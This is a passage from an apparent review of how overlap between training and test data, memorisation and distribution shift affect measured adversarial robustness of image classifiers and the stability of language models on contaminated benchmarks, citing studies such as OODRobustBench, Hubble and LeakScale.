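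$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(R_{\text{in}}^{A}-R_{\text{in}}^{B}\big),$$

which is about 1.2 points in this example and would be 4 points with $p$ = 10%.

Published methods often differ by less than that. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) compares CIFAR-100 results that include three successive robust accuracies of 29.33%, 30.03% and 30.81%. Rankings are most likely to reverse between a network trained to the end, which fits its training images closely, and one that stopped early to avoid robust overfitting. If both stopped early, their robust accuracies on copied images should be closer together, and the inflation should largely cancel out.

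### Overlap as a matter of degree

Test images can resemble training images to any degree, but the formula treats each one as either copied or not. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested five published methods for guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. They grouped the examples that were not in it (non-members) by distance from the nearest training example. On a set of location check-ins, the guesses were close to chance for the nearest non-members and improved as the distance grew. The trend was less clear for shopping records and CIFAR-100, where few non-members were close to any training example.

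This suggests that a model responds to a non-member much as it does to a member if the two are close enough. However, the methods used the model's confidence and loss on unperturbed examples, and some also used its internal state, so the result is only indirect evidence about robustness.

The robustness that a test image is guaranteed by its similarity to a training image shrinks as the distance between them grows. Suppose a network gives the correct label everywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training image, and a test image with the same label lies at a distance $d$ from it. Any change to the test image smaller than $\epsilon - d$ keeps it inside the region with the correct label, so its margin is at least $\epsilon - d$. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, a copy that differs by at most 3/255 in every pixel is safe against changes of up to 5/255, but not necessarily against the full 8/255.

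Most near-copies differ from the training image by far more than the small changes that adversarial training covers directly. For example, moving a photograph by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost the full range. Shifted copies may still benefit, because training usually includes randomly shifted and mirrored versions of each image. This doesn't help as much with copies that differ in colour or scale. Xu and Tan found that margins are slightly larger at the exact training image than at its shifted copies, which implies that part of the benefit is specific to the original.

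Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far test images are from training images, but only from those of a different class. They used the largest change in any single pixel value as the distance:

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
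| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.220 is about seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so no attack within that limit can turn a test image into a training image with a different label. This holds even for mislabelled training images, because Yang and colleagues used the labels as given. If a mislabelled photograph makes nearby CIFAR-10 images vulnerable, as in Sanyal and colleagues' account, the network must therefore give the wrong label to images well away from that photograph.

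These distances don't measure how many test images have near-copies in the training set, because a near-copy usually has the same label. A test image of a dog could be almost identical to a training image of a dog and still be far from every image of a cat. Measuring overlap would require the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of any class, preferably computed on features that change little when an image is shifted or its colours change.

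### Extra and generated training data

Robust training benefits from more data, but added data can overlap with the test set. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 images from Tiny Images to the CIFAR-10 training set. CIFAR-10 is itself a selection from Tiny Images, so this could have put test images into the training data. They chose the extra images with a classifier trained to recognise pictures that look like CIFAR-10, which would readily have picked the test images.

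To prevent this, they first removed every image within a straight-line distance of 2000/255 of any CIFAR-10 test image, a rule they took from Recht and colleagues. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so two images at this distance differ by about 36 brightness steps out of 255 in a typical value. The limit is about four and a half times the greatest straight-line distance an attacker can move an image by changing each value by at most 8/255.

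The rule reduced the collection from 79.3 million images to 65.8 million, removing about 1,350 images for every test image. Most of these can't have been copies of the same photo. Many were probably plain pictures, such as small objects on a pale background, which have similar pixel values whatever they show. Carmon and colleagues looked at pairs beyond the limit and found them substantially different, so the rule seems to have missed few obvious copies, but a heavily recoloured or shifted copy could still exceed the limit. Carmon and colleagues also don't mention removing the copies already in the original 50,000 training images.

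The network reached about 62% robust accuracy, compared with about 55% for the best earlier network under the same attack. Copied test images are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the training data had been filtered so broadly.

Gowal and colleagues used no outside images for CIFAR-10. They trained image generators on only the 50,000 training images, drew a million new images from each generator, and added them to the training data. These generators never saw the test set, so they cannot leak images from it. They can still reproduce a training image that has a copy in the test set, which strengthens an overlap that already existed.

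Adding training images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7%. Even extremely blurry images, sampled from a simple statistical summary of each class, raised it by 0.9 points. Extra data can therefore produce large gains without any new copies of test images.

The TinyImageNet experiment instead used a generator trained on all of ImageNet. TinyImageNet is a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, so the generator's training data may have included some of the test images. Robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points, and part of that gain could in principle come from the overlap.

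To check whether the generators were copying their training data, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator. For each image, they searched the training images, test images and other generated images for the closest one in a network's feature space. A generator that copied would produce images closer to the training set than to the test set.

| Source of the images | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image |
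|---|---|---|
| Blends of two training images | 90.34% | 3.91% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% |
| Diffusion model | 29.29% | 29.17% |

They interpret the difference for StyleGAN2, another generator, as slight memorisation of the training set. But the difference is only 91 images out of 10,000, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five.

The near-equal shares for the diffusion model rule out large-scale copying but not occasional copying. The comparison makes sense only if the training and test sets are the same size, so it must have used about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. If one generated image in twenty were a copy of a training image, only about one in a hundred would be a copy of one of those 10,000. That would shift the result by about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

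### Copies inside the training set

Copies can also occur within the training set. Barz and Denzler didn't search for these because they don't bias the test score in the same way. But if the images were split randomly into training and test sets, a training image is about as likely as a test image to have a copy among the training images. About 1,400 training images in CIFAR-10 and 4,500 in CIFAR-100 would then have one.

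Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, tested the effect by adding repeated images to the CIFAR-10 training set:

| Amount of duplication | Clean test accuracy, standard training | Clean test accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.72% | 41.16% |
| 30% | 74.12% | 27.39% |
| 60% | 75.11% | 20.90% |

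Under adversarial training, clean accuracy halved from 41% and robust accuracy did not improve. Aghabagherloo and colleagues conclude that duplicates harm adversarially trained networks, but they describe the experiment as a toy example, and the starting accuracy was very low. Gowal and colleagues' networks, trained against perturbations of essentially the same size, had clean accuracy above 90%. Repeating randomly chosen images mainly gives them more weight, which seems unlikely to halve the accuracy of a well-trained network. The result may reflect this training setup more than the effect of duplicates in general.

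Copies within the training set can make the memorisation score too low. The score is based on the assumption that a network trained without an image has to rely on general knowledge of the class. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this assumption fails when an unusual image has a copy in the training set. If one of the two is removed, the network still labels it correctly because the other remains. Neither image therefore receives a high score, even if the network has memorised both.

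The odd bee image had a memorisation score of 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. If the training set also contained a near-copy from which the network could learn the label equally well, the score would fall to 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, because the exact definition removes one image at a time and the near-copy would remain.

Feldman and Zhang's estimate is less affected, because it trains each network on a random 70% of the images. When the bee is left out, its twin is also left out 30% of the time, which gives a score of

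$$0.98 - (0.7\times 0.98 + 0.3\times 0.03) \approx 0.29.$$

This score is still above the 0.15 cut-off that Xu and colleagues used for atypical images. If the odd bee has two near-copies instead of one, both are missing only 9% of the time, so its score falls to about 0.09 and it no longer counts as atypical.

The same problem affects robustness experiments that remove random images from the training set. A removed image counts as a non-member even if a near-copy of it stays in the training set. The network may still be robust on that image, which would make the measured robustness gap between members and non-members too small.

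Becker and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on whether the network can learn an image's label from other images. They give every training image an additional random label and train an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The random label is unrelated to the image's content, so the layer can predict it only if the features identify the individual image. On CIFAR-100, the results for each image were stable across repeated estimates (correlation of about 0.9) but had almost no correlation with the memorisation score (0.08).

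The two measures therefore aren't interchangeable. An ordinary image can leave a recognisable trace in the network even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. The new measure has difficulty with exact copies, because the extra layer can't give the same input two different random labels. When copies differ slightly, it may detect memorisation that the older score misses.

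## Unfamiliar test data and excluded examples are different things

A non-member with a near-copy in the training set can behave somewhat like a member. Newly collected test images are usually non-members and also subject to distribution shift, and a model may be less robust on them for either reason.

### Four cases

For a network trained on ImageNet, all four combinations of membership and source exist. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000, are drawings, paintings or other renditions. Nearly all the rest are photographs. A separate test set, ImageNet-R, contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects.

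| | Familiar source | Unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A photograph in the training set | One of the few drawings in the training set |
| Non-member | A photograph in the ordinary test set | A painting in ImageNet-R |

Comparing training photographs with ImageNet-R changes both things at once. If $R$ is robust accuracy, the difference splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{shifted}} = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}) + (R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{shifted}}).$$

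The first bracket is the membership gap on photographs, and the second is the effect of the distribution shift on non-members.

The gap can also be divided in another way. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 90% on training photographs, 50% on new photographs, 80% on training drawings and 10% on new drawings. If we go from training photographs to new photographs and then to new drawings, membership and shift each account for 40 of the 80 points lost. If we go through training drawings instead, shift accounts for 10 points and membership for 70. Membership matters more for the drawings in this example because the network has memorised a few odd images. That is plausible, since Xu and colleagues' results imply a larger gap for atypical images than for ordinary ones. But robustness tests rarely measure accuracy separately on unfamiliar training examples, so in practice the comparison has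 to go through the ordinary test set.

### Robust accuracy on newly collected test sets

Recht and colleagues built the CIFAR-10.1 test set to imitate the original CIFAR-10 test set. Its 2,000 images cover the same ten classes and also come from Tiny Images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* calls the shift between the two sets "minute", yet widely used networks lost as much clean accuracy on the new one as the field had gained over several years.

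The best network on the original test set was also the best on the new one, and its lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 to 8 percentage points. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop in accuracy, that researchers had tuned their networks to the original test set for so long that its images had become a little like training examples. If that were the cause, the most recent networks should have lost the most accuracy.

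These figures are for clean accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust networks, also ran Croce and Hein's set of four attacks on CIFAR-10.1 and other variants of CIFAR-10. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 clearly tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants. This supports using the original test set to rank networks, but a correlation doesn't measure how far the scores fall. CIFAR-10.1 also has only 2,000 images, so chance can easily move a robust accuracy near 50% by two points in either direction, which is more than the difference between many published methods.

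### The large comparison in OODRobustBench

The most extensive measurements come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, in about 60,700 separate evaluations. The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: four new image sets for CIFAR-10 networks, four for ImageNet networks, and 15 corruptions used for both. (It also has six shifts in the type of attack, which use the ordinary test images.) For CIFAR-10, the dataset shifts are:

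| Test data | Difference from the CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 | New images from Tiny Images |
| CINIC | ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size |
| CIFAR-10-R | Artistic renditions from ImageNet-R, shrunk to the same size |
| 15 corruptions, each at five strengths | The same test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions |

The corruptions give the clearest comparison because each image appears both with and without the change. Membership and subject matter stay the same, so the corruption must cause any drop in robust accuracy. The new image sets are harder to interpret. CIFAR-10-R has no aeroplanes or horses, and ImageNet-A contains images chosen because existing networks misclassified them. A network can do badly on such a set because the images are difficult rather than because their source is unfamiliar. CIFAR-10.2 can be used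 to check this because it has 10,000 training images of its own. If networks trained on those images still did worse on its test images than on CIFAR-10's, its test images would probably be harder.

Li and colleagues average the results for the new image sets and the corruptions, giving each group equal weight. They then fit a straight line that predicts robust accuracy under shift from robust accuracy on the ordinary test set:

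| Networks and attack limit | Average drop in robust accuracy | Predicted ceiling under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 27 points | 43% |

The ceiling is the line's prediction for a network with 100% robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. No such network exists, so the ceiling extrapolates the trend well beyond the data.

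Within the range of existing networks, the line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between networks for most shifts ($R^2 > 0.9$). Robustness on ordinary test images is therefore a good guide to robustness on most shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy showed no evident relation to robust accuracy under shift.

The fit is weaker for CIFAR-10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast, and for several of these it gets worse when the worst networks are left out. A ranking of the best networks is therefore less reliable there than the overall fit suggests. One network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and this could not have been predicted from its ordinary score. Three other versions of the same method did not have this problem, so the cause was probably a detail of how that network was trained.

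Li and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks lose more under shift, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion. On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest ordinary robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under the dataset shifts, and the lowest of the 20 listed fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The stronger network lost 26 points and the weaker one lost 18, but the stronger one kept 63% of its robust accuracy while the weaker one kept 58%.

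Two studies use unfamiliar test images but don't attack them, so neither can show how robust a network is to attacks on such images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests adversarially trained networks on corrupted medical images and attacks the networks in a separate experiment. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 but measures only clean accuracy.

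### How much of the drop is clean accuracy

A network that misclassifies more of the shifted images to begin with has fewer correct answers left to attack. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy $A$ multiplied by $S$, the share of correct answers that survive the attack. If 0 marks the ordinary test set and 1 the shifted one, the drop splits in the same way as a difference in mean margins:

$$A_0S_0 - A_1S_1 = (A_0-A_1)\,S_0 + A_1\,(S_0-S_1).$$

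The first term again comes from clean accuracy, and the second from correct answers being easier to overturn. Applied to three networks in OODRobustBench, this gives:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share | Points lost through clean accuracy | Points lost through survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% | 13.0 | 13.3 |
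| CIFAR-10, least robust listed | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 52% → 39% | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% | 25.1 | 11.2 |

About half of the drop on CIFAR-10, and more than two thirds on ImageNet, would have occurred even if the attack had been no more effective against correct answers than it was on unshifted images. But correct answers on shifted images are also more fragile, since a smaller share of them survives the attack in every case.

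Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a geometric reason to expect both declines together. Take an image and make many copies of it, adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If a linear classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the decision boundary is

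$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an error rate of 1% implies a distance of 0.23, and an error rate of 10% implies 0.13. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, so even rare errors in noise imply that an attacker can find an error much closer. Ford and colleagues found that most test images in their deep networks came close to this relationship.

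For the noisy copies themselves, the relationship is a limit on any classifier. If a classifier gets 10% of the copies wrong, at least half of them lie within 0.13 of an error, so no training method can make a network robust on noisy images while it still often misclassifies them. The theorem covers only Gaussian noise, but something similar may happen with other shifts.

### An example from prompt tuning

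A study of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, shows that the surviving share can be misleading. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and replaces the general part of the phrase, "a photo of a", with numbers learned from examples. Adversarial prompt tuning uses attacked images as those examples.

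Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tuned prompts on 16 images from each of a set of "base" classes. They then attacked images from these classes and from new ones, with a limit of 4/255. The table gives averages over 11 datasets for their method, ADAPT, for an earlier method called APT, and for TeCoA, a robust version of CLIP without prompt tuning:

| Method | Base: clean | Base: robust | Base: surviving share | New: clean | New: robust | New: surviving share |
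|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no tuning | 44.51% | 14.62% | 32.8% | 42.16% | 16.14% | 38.3% |
| APT | 58.62% | 27.40% | 46.7% | 30.13% | 10.96% | 36.4% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% | 27.48% | 45.8% | 38.98% | 15.65% | 40.1% |

With ADAPT, robust accuracy is almost 12 points lower on the new classes, but the surviving share falls only from about 46% to 40%. By the formula above, lower clean accuracy accounts for 9.6 of the 11.8 points and the lower surviving share for the other 2.2. This might suggest that the tuned model is nearly as robust on new classes as on familiar ones, once it recognises the image.

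The untuned model's surviving share is higher on the new classes than on the base classes, so the new classes seem slightly easier to defend. ADAPT's surviving share is 13 points higher than the untuned model's on the base classes, but only 2 points higher on the new ones. The benefit of tuning therefore barely carried over to the new classes, and ADAPT's six-point fall from base to new classes understates the difference.

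The ratio also compares different mixes of images. Before the attack, the tuned model correctly classifies 60% of base-class images but only 39% of new-class images, and the 39% are probably the clearer ones. Suppose the extra 21 points of correct answers on base classes are borderline cases, and 20% of them survive the attack. About 60% of the other correct base-class answers must then survive, compared with 40% on new classes, which would be a 20-point difference between images of similar difficulty.

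Averaging over datasets also hides how much the gap between base and new classes varies. On ImageNet, ADAPT's robust accuracy was about the same on base classes (13.5%) and new ones (13.7%). On a set of flower photographs, it fell from 48.5% on base classes to 6.9% on new ones, and the surviving share fell from 59% to 28%.

These results don't show a membership gap, because the base-class test images weren't used for tuning either. They are familiar because tuning used other images of the same classes. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on new classes to features that withstand attacks only on the classes used for tuning. During tuning on one dataset, the gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss stayed nearly constant on base classes but kept widening on new ones. Memorising individual images would instead make the training images more robust than other images of the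 same classes.

### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

CLIP-style models do unusually well on sketches and paintings, but the hundreds of millions of web images they train on include many of both. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether close matches to the test images in the training data explained this success. Here, "robustness" means keeping clean accuracy under a distribution shift, with no attacker involved.

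They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, and added the ImageNet training set. They measured similarity between images with an existing CLIP model, which responds to both content and style. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was even closer to the test image. The remaining dataset was much larger than ImageNet but contained no closer match to any test image than ImageNet did. They then trained new models from scratch.

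| Training data | Images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12% | 67.88% |

The model still got 44.78% of the sketches right when it was trained without the images most similar to them. Networks trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that similarity between training and test images could not be the main explanation for the model's performance on the sketches.

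Their data also show why a correlation alone would have misled them. A LAION-trained model classified 69% of sketches correctly when the training set contained a duplicate, but only 35% when the nearest training image was quite different. Removing the close matches lowered overall accuracy by only about five points. Part of the 34-point difference probably arises because ordinary-looking sketches are both easier to classify and more likely to have a close match among millions of images.

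The 2024 follow-up, by several of the same researchers, found a gap in this argument, which is that removing the closest match to a sketch of a dog leaves other sketches of dogs, and of everything else, in the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. At least 6.4% of the supposedly corrected training set, roughly 12 million images, were renditions.

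They then built a training set of 57 million natural images, keeping only those the classifier labelled with high confidence, and compared it with other sets of the same size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

| Training data, 57 million images each | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
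| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images didn't fall. Adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy (middle row), so the many ambiguous images in the random sample were not the main cause of its advantage. The ratio between the natural-only model and the random-sample model stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs doesn't seem to substitute for including renditions.

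The follow-up explicitly revises the earlier conclusion and attributes CLIP's success on renditions largely to training on renditions. The original measurements still stand. Removing the nearest neighbours of the test images lowered accuracy on sketches by about a tenth, whereas removing their whole source lowered accuracy on renditions by 55%. The test sets and training sizes differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is large. A test image can be a non-member with no close match in the training data and still come from a familiar source.

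Both experiments measured clean accuracy, so they don't show that robustness to attack depends on the source to the same extent.

### How much of the drop comes from non-membership

When robust accuracy is lower on a shifted test set than on the ordinary one, the images' absence from the training data explains almost none of the drop, because neither set was used for training. Near-copies of training images in the ordinary test set are an exception, but on CIFAR-10 they raise the score on that set by at most about 1.7 points, compared with an average drop of 18 points under shift.

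The answer is very different when the comparison starts from the training images. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 96% on training images and 47% on test images, and the trend in OODRobustBench predicts an average of about 28% on shifted images. Of the 68-point difference between training and shifted images, about 49 points (roughly 70%) would then come from membership in the training set and 19 from the shift. Membership would account for a smaller share in a network that stopped training early enough to avoid robust overfitting.

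This estimate combines results from different networks and measures the membership gap only on familiar images. The gap may persist on blurred or noisy images, or it may shrink if a network loses its robustness around its training images once they are corrupted. Applying the same corruptions to training and test images and then attacking both would show which happens.

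## Language models: does having seen a question make the answer more stable?

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which can include the questions researchers later use to test them. A model has been exposed to a question if its training data includes that question or the text it comes from. Exposure corresponds to membership for an image, but it is harder to establish because few developers publish their training data.

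An attack on an image searches for the most damaging change within a size limit, whereas most tests of language models apply a fixed change, such as deleting every noun or rewording the question. These tests therefore measure stability under that change, not in the worst case.

Having seen a question in training could make a model's answer more stable or less stable. A model that has memorised the question and its answer may still recognise the question when some words are missing. But if the model has learned only the exact wording, its score on questions it has seen would collapse as soon as the wording changed.

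### Deleting and shuffling words

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the first prediction on eight large language models. Most of their questions consist of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. They took questions from MNLI, an old and widely copied collection, and from ANLI, whose authors wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. They then deleted all the nouns and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

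| System | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept much more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). The contrast was similar when the words were shuffled. The four open models kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI. Grok 4.7 is the exception, but it is a single model tested on 400 questions per task.

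Part of the loss comes from the models shifting towards one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions. Its raw accuracy suggests that it kept only 22% of its performance, but correcting for this preference raises the figure to 49%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis couldn't make the correction for Mistral Large 3, so its 36% may be too low.

RoBERTa's result is evidence against memorisation as the explanation for the high figures on MNLI. The model had the highest figure, although it was trained on MNLI's training questions and not on the test questions.

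The training data of the OLMo models are public, so researchers can also check exposure directly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of these data for 13-word sequences from each question. They found the premises of 72% of the questions in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MNLI. The models were less stable on the benchmark whose premises were more common in the training data.

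They also compared questions whose premise they had found with the other questions in the same benchmark. Four models, four datasets and five perturbations gave 80 comparisons. In seven of these, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, with differences in both directions, and the average difference was −0.8 points. If exposure had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about four intervals would exclude zero by chance, and seven or more would do so about one time in ten.

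This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise doesn't help. It is much weaker evidence about memorised questions, because a premise alone contains neither the question nor the answer. The search found long hypotheses for only 1% to 4% of questions, and the resulting 10 to 18 questions per task were too few to compare. It also finds only exact overlap. The training data for Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer are not public, so OLMo's data are only a stand-in for them.

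### New questions in the old style

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the stability on MNLI to surface cues. People who write a contradicting hypothesis often use words such as "not" or "never", and these remain when the nouns are removed. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of MNLI correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the questions this classifier could answer than on the others when the nouns were removed. It lost more on them than on the others when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed "not" and "never". Two other open models showed the same reversal, but the hosted models mostly did not.

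A stronger test used 368 new questions built on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 of them in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. (The other 52 questions paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.) Volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns deleted, the models kept these shares of their above-chance accuracy:

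| Model | MNLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 54% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 52% | 37% |

All eight models were slightly more stable on new questions in the style of MNLI than on MNLI itself, whereas the stability should have disappeared on the new questions if memorisation explained it. All eight were also more stable on the MNLI-style questions than on those without cues, but when only nouns and verbs were left, this order reversed in all seven models tested.

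However, the new questions were easier. The models got at least 98% of the MNLI-style ones right before any perturbation, compared with 67% to 89% on MNLI, and this difference could hide a small benefit from exposure. Most labels also come from a single volunteer, and the hypotheses without cues are longer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat the results as evidence that memorisation is not the main explanation, but not as proof that the models never saw MNLI.

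General knowledge can also make answers stable. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage. They had probably learned the answers from biomedical text in general.

### Test questions planted in the training data

Questions that appear in a training corpus may differ in other ways from those that don't. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which test questions to put into the training data. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Both models in a pair had the same training text, except that one model's text also included inserted passages, some of which were benchmark questions with their correct answers. Each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

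In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies generally had less effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens. Models that saw the copies only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. The presence of a question in the training data is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the score.

One benchmark, WinoGrande, is directly relevant to stability. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two options, and has a twin with slightly different wording and the opposite answer. In an invented pair, "The sofa didn't fit through the door because the ___ was too wide" has the answer "sofa", and replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes it "door". Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The models did worse on the twins of inserted questions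 than on questions they had not seen in any form.

A model would behave like this if it recognised the sentence and repeated the memorised answer. Both predictions can then be right, because the memorised answer stays correct when a change to the sentence preserves the right answer, and becomes wrong when the change reverses it. Researchers who delete nouns still count the original label as correct, so recognising the sentence can raise a model's score on their tests, but it lowers the score on the WinoGrande twins, where the correct answer is reversed.

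Recognition also depended on the question's format. When a model had seen WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and was then tested on comparing completed sentences, its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, even though the correct answers were the same.

Paraphrases gave mixed results. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, still scored at chance on the originals. But this may be limited evidence about paraphrasing, because the models may have been too weak to use what they had learned in a multiple-choice format. Models of the same sizes trained on 100 billion tokens without the inserted text scored only 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

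With invented biographies, learning from paraphrases did carry over. Given the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail 89% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Training on many wordings of a fact seems to make it easier to recall in a new one.

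ELLie tests models on sentences with words left out, and many of its questions share a first sentence. By accident, the random assignment put some of these questions into the training data and left out others with the same first sentence. Models trained on this data scored above 50% on the left-out questions, while models without any inserted text scored close to zero. Some of this difference may come from learning the answer format, but near-copies can clearly make a supposedly unseen question partly familiar.

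### The causal effect of exposure

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a crossover comparison on a language model's training data. It uses 2,048 newly generated tasks, half of them database queries and half short Python functions. Each task has a unique key and four candidate values, only one of which makes the program pass every test. The task doesn't reveal which value belongs to the key, so a model that hasn't learned the link can only guess.

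Singh split the tasks for each programming language into two halves and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, on one half each. Every task was thus exposed for one adapter and unexposed for the other, which rules out differences in difficulty. Singh then tested the original tasks, paraphrases of them, and restructured versions with different names for the tables or data fields:

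| Model and task | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect in points | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

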